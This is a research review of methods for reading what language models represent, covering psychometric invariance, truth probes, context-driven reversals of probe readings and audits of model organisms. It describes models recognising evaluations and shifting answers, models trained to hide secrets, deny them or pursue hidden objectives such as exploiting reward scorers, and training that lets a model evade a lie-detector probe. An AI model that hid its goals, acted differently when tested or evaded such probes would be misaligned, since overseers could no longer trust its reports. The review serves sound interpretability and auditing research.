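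In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave four language models varying amounts of information about real survey respondents and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those people. They then compared the networks of relations among the answers. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected grouping into five traits however much information it received, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. The loadings, which measure how strongly each question is tied to its trait, were not equal in any comparison between the people and their simulated versions, and they differed significantly for more than half of the questions. A one-point gap between two simulated people may therefore not indicate the same difference in a trait as it would between two real people.

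Researchers apply the same reasoning to tests of ability. If a maths problem and its translation measure the same skill, the problem should be about as hard, relative to the others, in both languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports significant differences from English for 48.3% of the problems in MGSM, a set of school maths problems, averaged over ten languages, and for 31.8% of those in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over six languages. For the affected questions, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Some of this may be due to translations that changed the question itself, in which case there is no reason to expect its difficulty to stay the same.

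*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats prompt formats as the groups. Its data come from five open models and 6,005 combinations of features such as the order of the answer options. The models' scores depended strongly on the format. The dissertation notes that a format can change both how hard a task is and how capable the model is, which group membership in human testing normally does not.

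*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls these tests irrelevant to a model's ability to simulate personality, because they are so sensitive that they also detect differences between human cultures. This is a fair objection to treating a failed test as proof that a model can't imitate people. But it doesn't help explain why a score rose from 3 to 4, since the intercept may have moved in a human population too.

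### Choosing between explanations by their stability

Measurement invariance starts from a known trait, but when several internal quantities could explain a system's answers, an observer can check which of them keeps the same relation to the answers as conditions change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this idea into a method for finding the direct causes of an outcome. The method tests every set of predictors and calls a set stable if it predicts the outcome by the same rule, with the same spread of errors, in every environment. It then keeps only the predictors that belong to all the stable sets.

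A hypothetical model scores health claims, and a positive score means yes. Its scores might depend on whether it represents the claim as true (T) or on whether it represents the user as believing the claim (U). Both variables are 1 for yes and −1 for no, and half the claims are true. The score is actually U plus random noise. The observer has data from two groups of users. People in group 1 are right about 90% of the claims, while people in group 2 believe 80% of the claims regardless of whether they are true.

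| Predictors | Group 1 | Group 2 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average score 0 | Average score 0.6 | No |
| T | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0 | No |
| U | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Yes |
| T and U | Slopes 0 and 1 | Slopes 0 and 1 | Yes |

Only U is in both stable sets, so the method keeps U. T predicts the scores well in group 1, so an observer with data from that group alone could easily have concluded that the model reports what it represents as true.

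If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the method includes a false cause at most 5% of the time. The full set of true causes is stable, so unless the test wrongly rejects that set, every predictor the method keeps is a true cause.

Because the method is this cautious, it often returns no predictors, as it should when there is only one environment. It would also return none if people in group 2 believed a random half of the claims. The scores would then have the same distribution in both groups, so the empty set of predictors would count as stable.

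Peters and colleagues don't require the observer to know what differs between environments, but they assume that the environments don't act directly on the outcome. In most of the paper, they also assume that no hidden variable influences the outcome and that the relations are linear. The first assumption is the difficult one for AI systems, because a context that changes the readout also changes the relation between U and the score, and then even the correct set of predictors can fail. When no set passes, the observer learns that an assumption is wrong or a predictor is missing. The observer also has to measure T and U inside the model, or use facts about the claims and users as rough substitutes.

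### Different routes to the same place

When researchers know the true state of the environment, they can test whether a model's predictions follow it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using Nerode's definition of a state. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the continuations it allows differ in the right ways after histories that lead to different states.

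Each test catches errors that the other misses. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, until all are full. A model that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of states, because columns rarely fill up before the end. Because it treats all histories alike, it gets a perfect compression score but never distinguishes one board from another.

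The main experiment used transformers trained to predict the next turn of taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route began with the origin and destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | .10 | .20 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | .50 | 1.00 |

The low scores coincided with fragile navigation. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in ten with the legal turn the model considered least likely, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced three turns in four. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the street map.

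Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They compared 146 pairs of routes, where both routes in a pair ended at the same intersection. The hidden states encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The errors arose later, on long rides that were still far from the destination, when the signal for the current position weakened and similar representations of other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

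The compression test correctly detected that the model's predictions depended on the route. By Nerode's definition, the two routes therefore left the model in different states, even if both states encode the same intersection. The test couldn't show whether the map was wrong or the model was using a good map badly. The random-walk model had scored best in the original tests, so its accurate map doesn't establish whether the shortest-path model has one.

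In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how models learn new tasks. They gave each true state a random label, trained a model further on a few labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other inputs. They repeated this with many sets of labels and measured how often the model gave the same label to inputs in the same state, and how often it gave different labels to inputs in different states. A model that gives every input the same label scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

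A transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello scored .70 and .62. The same network without that training scored .71 and .84, so learning to predict moves had not made it generalise by board position. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues similarly found that the taxi model has similar representations for intersections with the same legal turns.

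Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, the formulas that best fitted its predictions were nonsensical and differed across five samples of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates and some noise added during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could use only the two most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. A model that fails a test for Newton's laws may therefore have learned another way to predict the same orbits.

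### When the system can recognise the test

Anyone who tests a system to predict its behaviour in ordinary use assumes that the test differs from ordinary use only in irrelevant ways. This assumption is doubtful if the system can tell the two apart.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on hidden states could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above .7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Phi families, the ability to detect evaluations improves with model size, following a power law. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shown transcripts of alignment tests, often identified the tests and their exact purpose.

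Even if a probe distinguishes evaluation prompts from other prompts, that doesn't show that the model acts on the difference. The probe could also be detecting a distinctive style in the evaluation prompts, such as multiple-choice options.

There is some evidence that answers do change. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, in which language models' answers to personality questions moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait as the questions accumulated, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The summary attributes this to the models implicitly detecting an evaluation, and adds that the effect grew with capability. Opposite statements would not expose such a shift, because a model that answers like a calm person rates "I worry about things" lower and "I keep my cool" higher.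 The method of Meyer and colleagues therefore counts the change as a trait.

Adding more conditions doesn't solve the problem if they all share the factor that might affect the answers. An observer might ask the knuckle question in a hundred wordings and get the same answer each time. If the model recognises all hundred as test questions, the observer has varied the wording but not whether the model is being tested. The answers would look the same whether or not being tested affects them. Invariant causal prediction could not detect that effect either, because being tested never varies in the data.

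Records of ordinary use include the condition that matters. But users decide what changes between conversations, and they usually change several things at once. The observer also often doesn't know the correct answer.

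## Probes on activations when the context changes

An observer who can read a model's activations doesn't have to rely on its answers. A probe might show that the model still represents the knuckle claim as false even after it has started to answer yes during a conversation. But the researcher trains the probe in some contexts and applies it in others, where its readings may not be reliable.

### How a linear probe works

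To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false and stores the hidden state at the last token of each. In Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe is

p(true | h) = σ(w·(h − μ)),  with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where h is the hidden state, μ is the average of the training states and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If h − μ is (3, 1) and w is (1, −1), the dot product is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The vector w is called a truth direction, because moving a hidden state along it raises the probability.

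The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. The usual score is again the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A score near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly but in the wrong order.

Testing probes on new statements is essential. For one task, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on 1,116 statements about cities, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, each of which contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with one weight per number can fit almost any labelling of 1,116 statements, even a random one.

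### Control tasks and interventions

A good score on new data can still mislead. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, describe two explanations for it: the representation is rich in knowledge, or the probe has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell them apart. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. It could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, and "walk" will appear in the test text too. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. Only memorising can produce a good score. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

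selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 96% on the real task and 70% on the control task is better evidence about the hidden states than one that scores 97% and 92%, because its selectivity is 26 points rather than 5. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. For example, a control task always gives "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. Zhu and Rudzicz found that control tasks and the alternative proposed in that paper largely agree on which probes to prefer.

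Memorising is less of a concern for truth probes if every test statement is new, because a probe couldn't then predict random labels. The larger worry is that the probe uses information the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts will be accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them and won't trade on them.

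Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and watching the output. The simplest method, steering, replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the size of the change. If d represents truth and the model relies on it, steering should change how the model treats claims.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a direction that detects truth in every kind of material can be less useful for steering a model than directions that detect it in only one kind. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The narrower directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07.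 They suggest that the general direction may combine several narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the model's answers.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30b, using statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On a new topic, scientific facts, the probes were 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to 37–41%. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

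They argue that the problem goes beyond negation. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and in such statements truth coincides with many other properties. The probe might instead detect that a claim is commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Better data can rule out some of these properties, but ruling out all of them would require statements whose labels are uncertain.

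Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a probe without labels to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from one half. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes met these conditions, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. At one layer, the average probability was .97 for plain statements and .04 for negated ones, so that probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Consistency can't single out truth in any case, because the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

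Poulis and colleagues' results show that probes don't always fail on negated statements. They trained a probe on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them well. A poor choice of layer doesn't obviously explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, though, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. They also used an older model and a more flexible probe.

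In Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the two philosophers reply to their own objections by proposing four standards, each of which a representation can meet to some degree:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about claims that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It stays consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines claims.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding works across subjects.
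- **Use.** The model relies on it in the way that a belief would guide behaviour.

They note that a truth direction whose sign flipped from one subject to another would count as a different code and so violate uniformity. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found such a flip within a single conversation.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

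The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once with each possible answer filled in, and recorded the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them see how the model represented an answer it would not have given. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and kept the rest for testing.

Their main measure is the margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, before the function σ turns it into a probability, then

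margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)],

summed over the questions. For a single question, scores of 2 and −1 give a margin of 3. If they change to −1.5 and 1, the margin is −2.5, and the probe now rates the non-factual answer as the more factual one.

The researchers first trained the probe on questions with no earlier conversation. Then they added a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, followed by two examples. The margin shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed.

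The first probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the factual answer as factual in both cases. They used this more robust probe in later experiments.

### Reversal on the topic of the conversation

The researchers then gave Gemma two conversations that it had not taken part in, formatted as if it had. One was a published discussion about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. After each turn, they tested the robust probe on general questions and on questions related to the conversation.

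The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. For related questions it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
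| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe's results on general facts were stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where it worked well on general questions, including in the conversations they were about to study. But the difference between general and related questions also appeared in the other layers where the probe worked.

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

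- **Gemma's own replies.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its replies. The reversal was similar, so it doesn't depend on someone else's words.
- **A two-sided argument.** In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.
- **Fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the sun, written at the user's request, hardly changed the margin for related questions. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.
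- **A late correction.** After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions rose but stayed below zero.

Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version changed in a similar way but less strongly, and the 4-billion version changed little. The opposite-day reversal also appeared in Qwen3 14B, another company's model, but that model did no better than chance on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test the main result on it. They used few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions.

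Steering could also have opposite effects in different contexts. The researchers found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the correct answer was yes. Without earlier text, steering along it made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer no. If the state is the position along this direction, the conversation changed how that state affected the answer. The consciousness conversation didn't cause this reversal. These experiments used a different token from the factuality probe, so they don't show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction.

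### Belief, role or a faulty probe

The reversals have at least three possible explanations. Gemma may have changed what it represents as true. It may be representing what the character it is playing would hold. Or the probe may never have measured factuality. This table shows which answer has each property that the probe might have learned to detect:

| Property of the answer | General facts, no earlier text | General facts, opposite day | Chakras, after the conversation |
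|---|---|---|---|
| It is true | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| The model is likely to give it | Factual | Non-factual | Non-factual |
| The character would believe it | Factual | Factual | Non-factual |

Lampinen and colleagues trained the robust probe in the first two contexts. This rules out the second property but not the third, because a character who says the opposite of what they think on opposite day still thinks the earth is smaller than the sun. The third property and a real change in what the model represents as true both predict the reversal, so the reversal alone can't distinguish between the first two explanations.

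The two-sided argument favours the role explanation, because a belief that changed every time the speaker changed would be of little use in predicting what the model does next. The weak effect of stories also favours it, since the model writes the story but doesn't play a character in it. Lampinen and colleagues prefer this explanation. However, Herrmann and Levinstein allow for beliefs that change temporarily during a conversation, so the speed of a change doesn't by itself rule out a changed belief.

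Other evidence complicates the role explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and tested false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light waves. Instructions to play the character changed what Llama 3.3 70B said but barely changed the truth probe's scores. The truth direction was also almost at right angles (cosine −.003) to the direction that separated falsehoods the character would believe from those the character would reject. This probe, at least, was therefore not just detecting the character's opinions.

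The difference may come from the questions. Playing a conscious character may change whom "you" refers to in "Do you experience qualia?", but it doesn't change what a claim about the aether means. The two studies also used different models and induced the role differently. Sturgeon and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of a statement in the user's message, but they report that placing the statement in the model's own message made no significant difference.

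They also found changes that went deeper than playing a role. On a scale where the average false claim scores 0 and the average true claim scores 1, they measured how far training moved false claims towards true. They then had the model assert each claim, challenged it, and recorded how often it defended the claim and how often it used the claim in later reasoning:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Used it in reasoning |
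|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | +.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on harmful examples | +.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Its probe score is for false claims about historical atrocities, while the behavioural figures cover a wider range of claims. Training on in-character answers changed both the probe score and the behaviour little. In the other two rows, the model defended false claims about equally often, but the change in probe score was more than twice as large in one as in the other.

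*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the third explanation can arise. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is rewarded for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations can't distinguish them. On conversations with rivals, that probe's AUC was .006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states.

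Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a stored copy of the bit from the prompt rather than a judgement the model had made. The second probe's score also doesn't show that the model used the bit.

Training a new probe for each condition can also create an apparent change. Jayabahu tried 14 differently worded instructions on Llama-3.1-8B without altering its weights. With one wording, a probe trained under that wording scored .080 on rivals, while a probe trained under another wording scored .986 on the same trials. Both were perfect on allies. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their probe fixed, but a fixed probe can fail if the model starts storing the same information along a different direction.

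A better test of the three explanations would begin with conversations in which the character accepts some true and some false claims and rejects others of both kinds, so that truth and the character's opinions vary independently. Researchers could then train separate probes for truth and for the character's opinions, and apply both after a new conversation. If only the opinion probe's output changes, that favours the role explanation. If neither probe's output changes in the same way as the output of Lampinen and colleagues' original probe, the original was probably detecting something else.

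Researchers would still need to test how the model uses the directions their probes find. After the chakras conversation, they could ask one copy of the model to continue in character and another to plan a patient's treatment, then steer along each direction in both copies. If the character's opinions affect only the in-character reply, the model is keeping them separate from what it relies on elsewhere. If the model plans the treatment as though the chakra claims were true, and steering towards truth corrects the plan, the conversation has also changed what the model relies on outside the role.

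### New topics, formats and longer contexts

Probes often transfer well. Ying and colleagues tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of claims: those true by definition and those about the world, logic, fictional worlds and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind also worked on the others. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on contrasting honest and dishonest instructions. These probes detected strategic deception in new situations with an AUC of .96 to .999.

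Other results are mixed:

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B | Plain statements | Statements in a chat | .99 |
| Sturgeon and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Plain statements | Statements in a chat | .92 |
| Poulis and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Sums with one operation | Facts about cities | .96 |
| Poulis and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below .65 |
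| Poulis and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | .57 |
| Ying and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Claims of four kinds | Answers changed to please a user | .62 |

In the counting task, a probe trained directly on lists of five cities scored .82. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth that the transferred probe missed. The layer also matters when the format changes. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score of .92 came from layer 56, while the same test gave chance results at layers 24 to 30.

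Even a neutral instruction can change the truth direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new directions for facts about cities were almost at right angles to the old ones, and probes trained on plain statements did much worse at some layers. But with such instructions, probes trained on sums with one operation transferred perfectly to facts about cities, compared with a score of .96 without them.

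Probes can transfer well even when the angle between them is large. Hidden states barely vary along most directions, so differences between probes along those directions have little effect on their scores. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

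*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how adding a relevant passage changes the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The directions with and without the passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never the same. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it.

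The angle shows how the passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, which may not be a change in how the models represent truth. For each statement, the researchers told the model to support it and, separately, to refute it, then subtracted one hidden state from the other. The statement's truth determines only the order of subtraction, which is the same with and without the passage, so it doesn't affect the angle.

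*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that could classify general facts without earlier text. After a conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general facts, unlike the probe trained with labels.

Probes may also detect lies that a model is instructed to tell but miss lies it has learned to tell. Cooney (2026) compared 31 models in *Did you lie?* and found that probes for instructed lying worked better in more capable models. The probes performed much worse on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that differed from what they said.

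### Training on several contexts

Training a probe in more than one context helps because it separates properties that coincide in any single context. The opposite-day examples separate truth from the expected answer, as do Jayabahu's rivals. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their data, including the answers changed to please a user, and it did about as well on each kind of data as a probe trained on that kind alone.

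A joint probe can succeed even if the model has no single representation of truth. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers. The first is 1 for true factual claims, −1 for false ones, and 0 for answers that might be flattery. The second is 1 for honest answers of that kind, −1 for dishonest ones, and 0 for factual claims. A probe trained on only one kind of statement learns nothing about the other. A probe that adds the two numbers classifies both kinds correctly, even if no part of the model adds them.

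Joint training also can't separate properties that always occur together in the training contexts. In the knuckle case, a researcher could train a probe on other health claims, after conversations in which users tell stories that support true claims as often as false ones. The probe then couldn't succeed just by detecting the user's opinion. It could still confuse truth with medical consensus, because the two would match on all these claims. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that a developer could also defeat a probe by training the model to evade it.

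Finally, the labels record whether each claim is true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. If some of the users' stories lead the model to represent false claims as true, the researcher still labels those claims false. Training then favors a probe that misses the change and detects whatever trace of the correct answer remains. After the ten messages about the aunt, such a probe might indicate that the model still represents the knuckle claim as false, even if the model no longer uses that information.

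## What access to activations adds to outputs

Reading a model's activations is worthwhile only if it gives the observer information they could not have got from outputs. To test this, researchers have to try both kinds of access on the same model. The results depend heavily on what counts as an output, because a model's token probabilities can reveal a judgement that is not apparent from its text.

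### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not write

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have more factual knowledge than their outputs show. They measure a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. An outside score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an inside score can use its hidden states. For their inside score, they applied a linear probe to the hidden states after the model had read the question and a proposed answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some inside score ranks answers better than every outside score.

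They asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | .980 | .465 |
| Volvo | Yes | .012 | .926 | .080 |
| BMW | No | .761 | .941 | .024 |
| BMW Group | No | .001 | .980 | .065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | .245 | .028 |
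| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | .002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The probe puts all eight pairs in the right order, although it gives even the best answer a probability below one half.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best outside score for every model and type of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

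More sampling did not close the gap. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. When they added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of the questions. This result is more convincing because the probe's correct training examples were the model's own most likely answers, which should, if anything, have biased the probe against an answer the model never writes.

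The 40% figure is less certain. The definition requires the probe to beat every outside score, but the researchers tried only three. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the outside scores were not trained. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's replies to follow-up questions, and on factual questions it beat a classifier trained on a hidden state. Some of the 40% may therefore be due to the greater effort put into the probe.

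### A judgement behind a misplaced threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises, which it did in half of them. The model answered yes every time, so its answers couldn't be used to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. A probe on its hidden states distinguished the two with an AUC of .964.

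The log-ratio of "yes" to "no" did nearly as well, at .887. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it never fell below zero, so the model never answered "no". In signal detection terms, the model was sensitive to validity but had a badly placed criterion.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | .500 | .932 | .848 |
| AUC of the log-ratio | .887 | .979 | .980 |
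| AUC of the probe | .964 | .989 | .989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | .810 | .927 | .942 |

Four worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81.4%, about as much as moving the threshold did. An observer who saw only the text could therefore have recovered much of the judgement by changing the context. The largest model's written answers were worse than the mid-sized model's mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

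Changing the labels could reverse the readout. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the AUC of its log-ratio fell to .03 with one ordering of the options.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That may be true of tasks like theirs, but a misplaced threshold can't explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, who measured only the order of the answers to each question. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change that order. The logic problems Villuri and colleagues used also supply the premises, whereas a model asked who made a bus has to rely on what it learned in training.

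### Changing the question instead of sampling more

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts using text alone, which let them study closed models. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that precedes it in Wikipedia. They count it as known if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly. Two of the questions reverse the fact, for example by asking which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

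GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. When models designed for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had not known directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

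Their two standards exaggerate the difference between encoding and knowing, since encoding requires only one success in two tasks and knowing requires four out of four. This doesn't explain the effect of reasoning, because the four questions stay the same when reasoning is added. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning lets models reach correct answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable, even for simple questions that need no intermediate steps. The 1,000 samples in the 2025 study were short, direct answers, so they probably understate what an observer could learn from text.

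### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can check a factual answer against the world, but to check claims about hidden information in a model, they usually have to put that information there themselves. Models prepared this way are often called model organisms, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of language model. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction, and one tailors its advice to the user's gender. All three deny having the information when asked. A smaller language model acted as auditor. It was told what sort of secret to look for and had to guess it from one exchange, with or without the output of an extra tool.

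Tools that read activations usually helped the auditor on ordinary questions. The same tools, applied to the original model before the secret was planted, helped only with the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful information came from the planted secret, not from the wording of the exchange.

When the auditor asked about the secret directly, output-only methods that sampled text outside the usual question-and-answer format succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the user's gender. The activation tools also did better than the exchange alone, but by a smaller margin. Almost no method worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations don't contain it. A secret stored in the weights becomes part of the internal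 state only when something in the text prompts the model to retrieve it.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' replies during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that successful teams inspected features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. But the audit doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

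Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then received one of two kinds of training against confessing, which made 56 models in total. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses, any one of which could make it a success.

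| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
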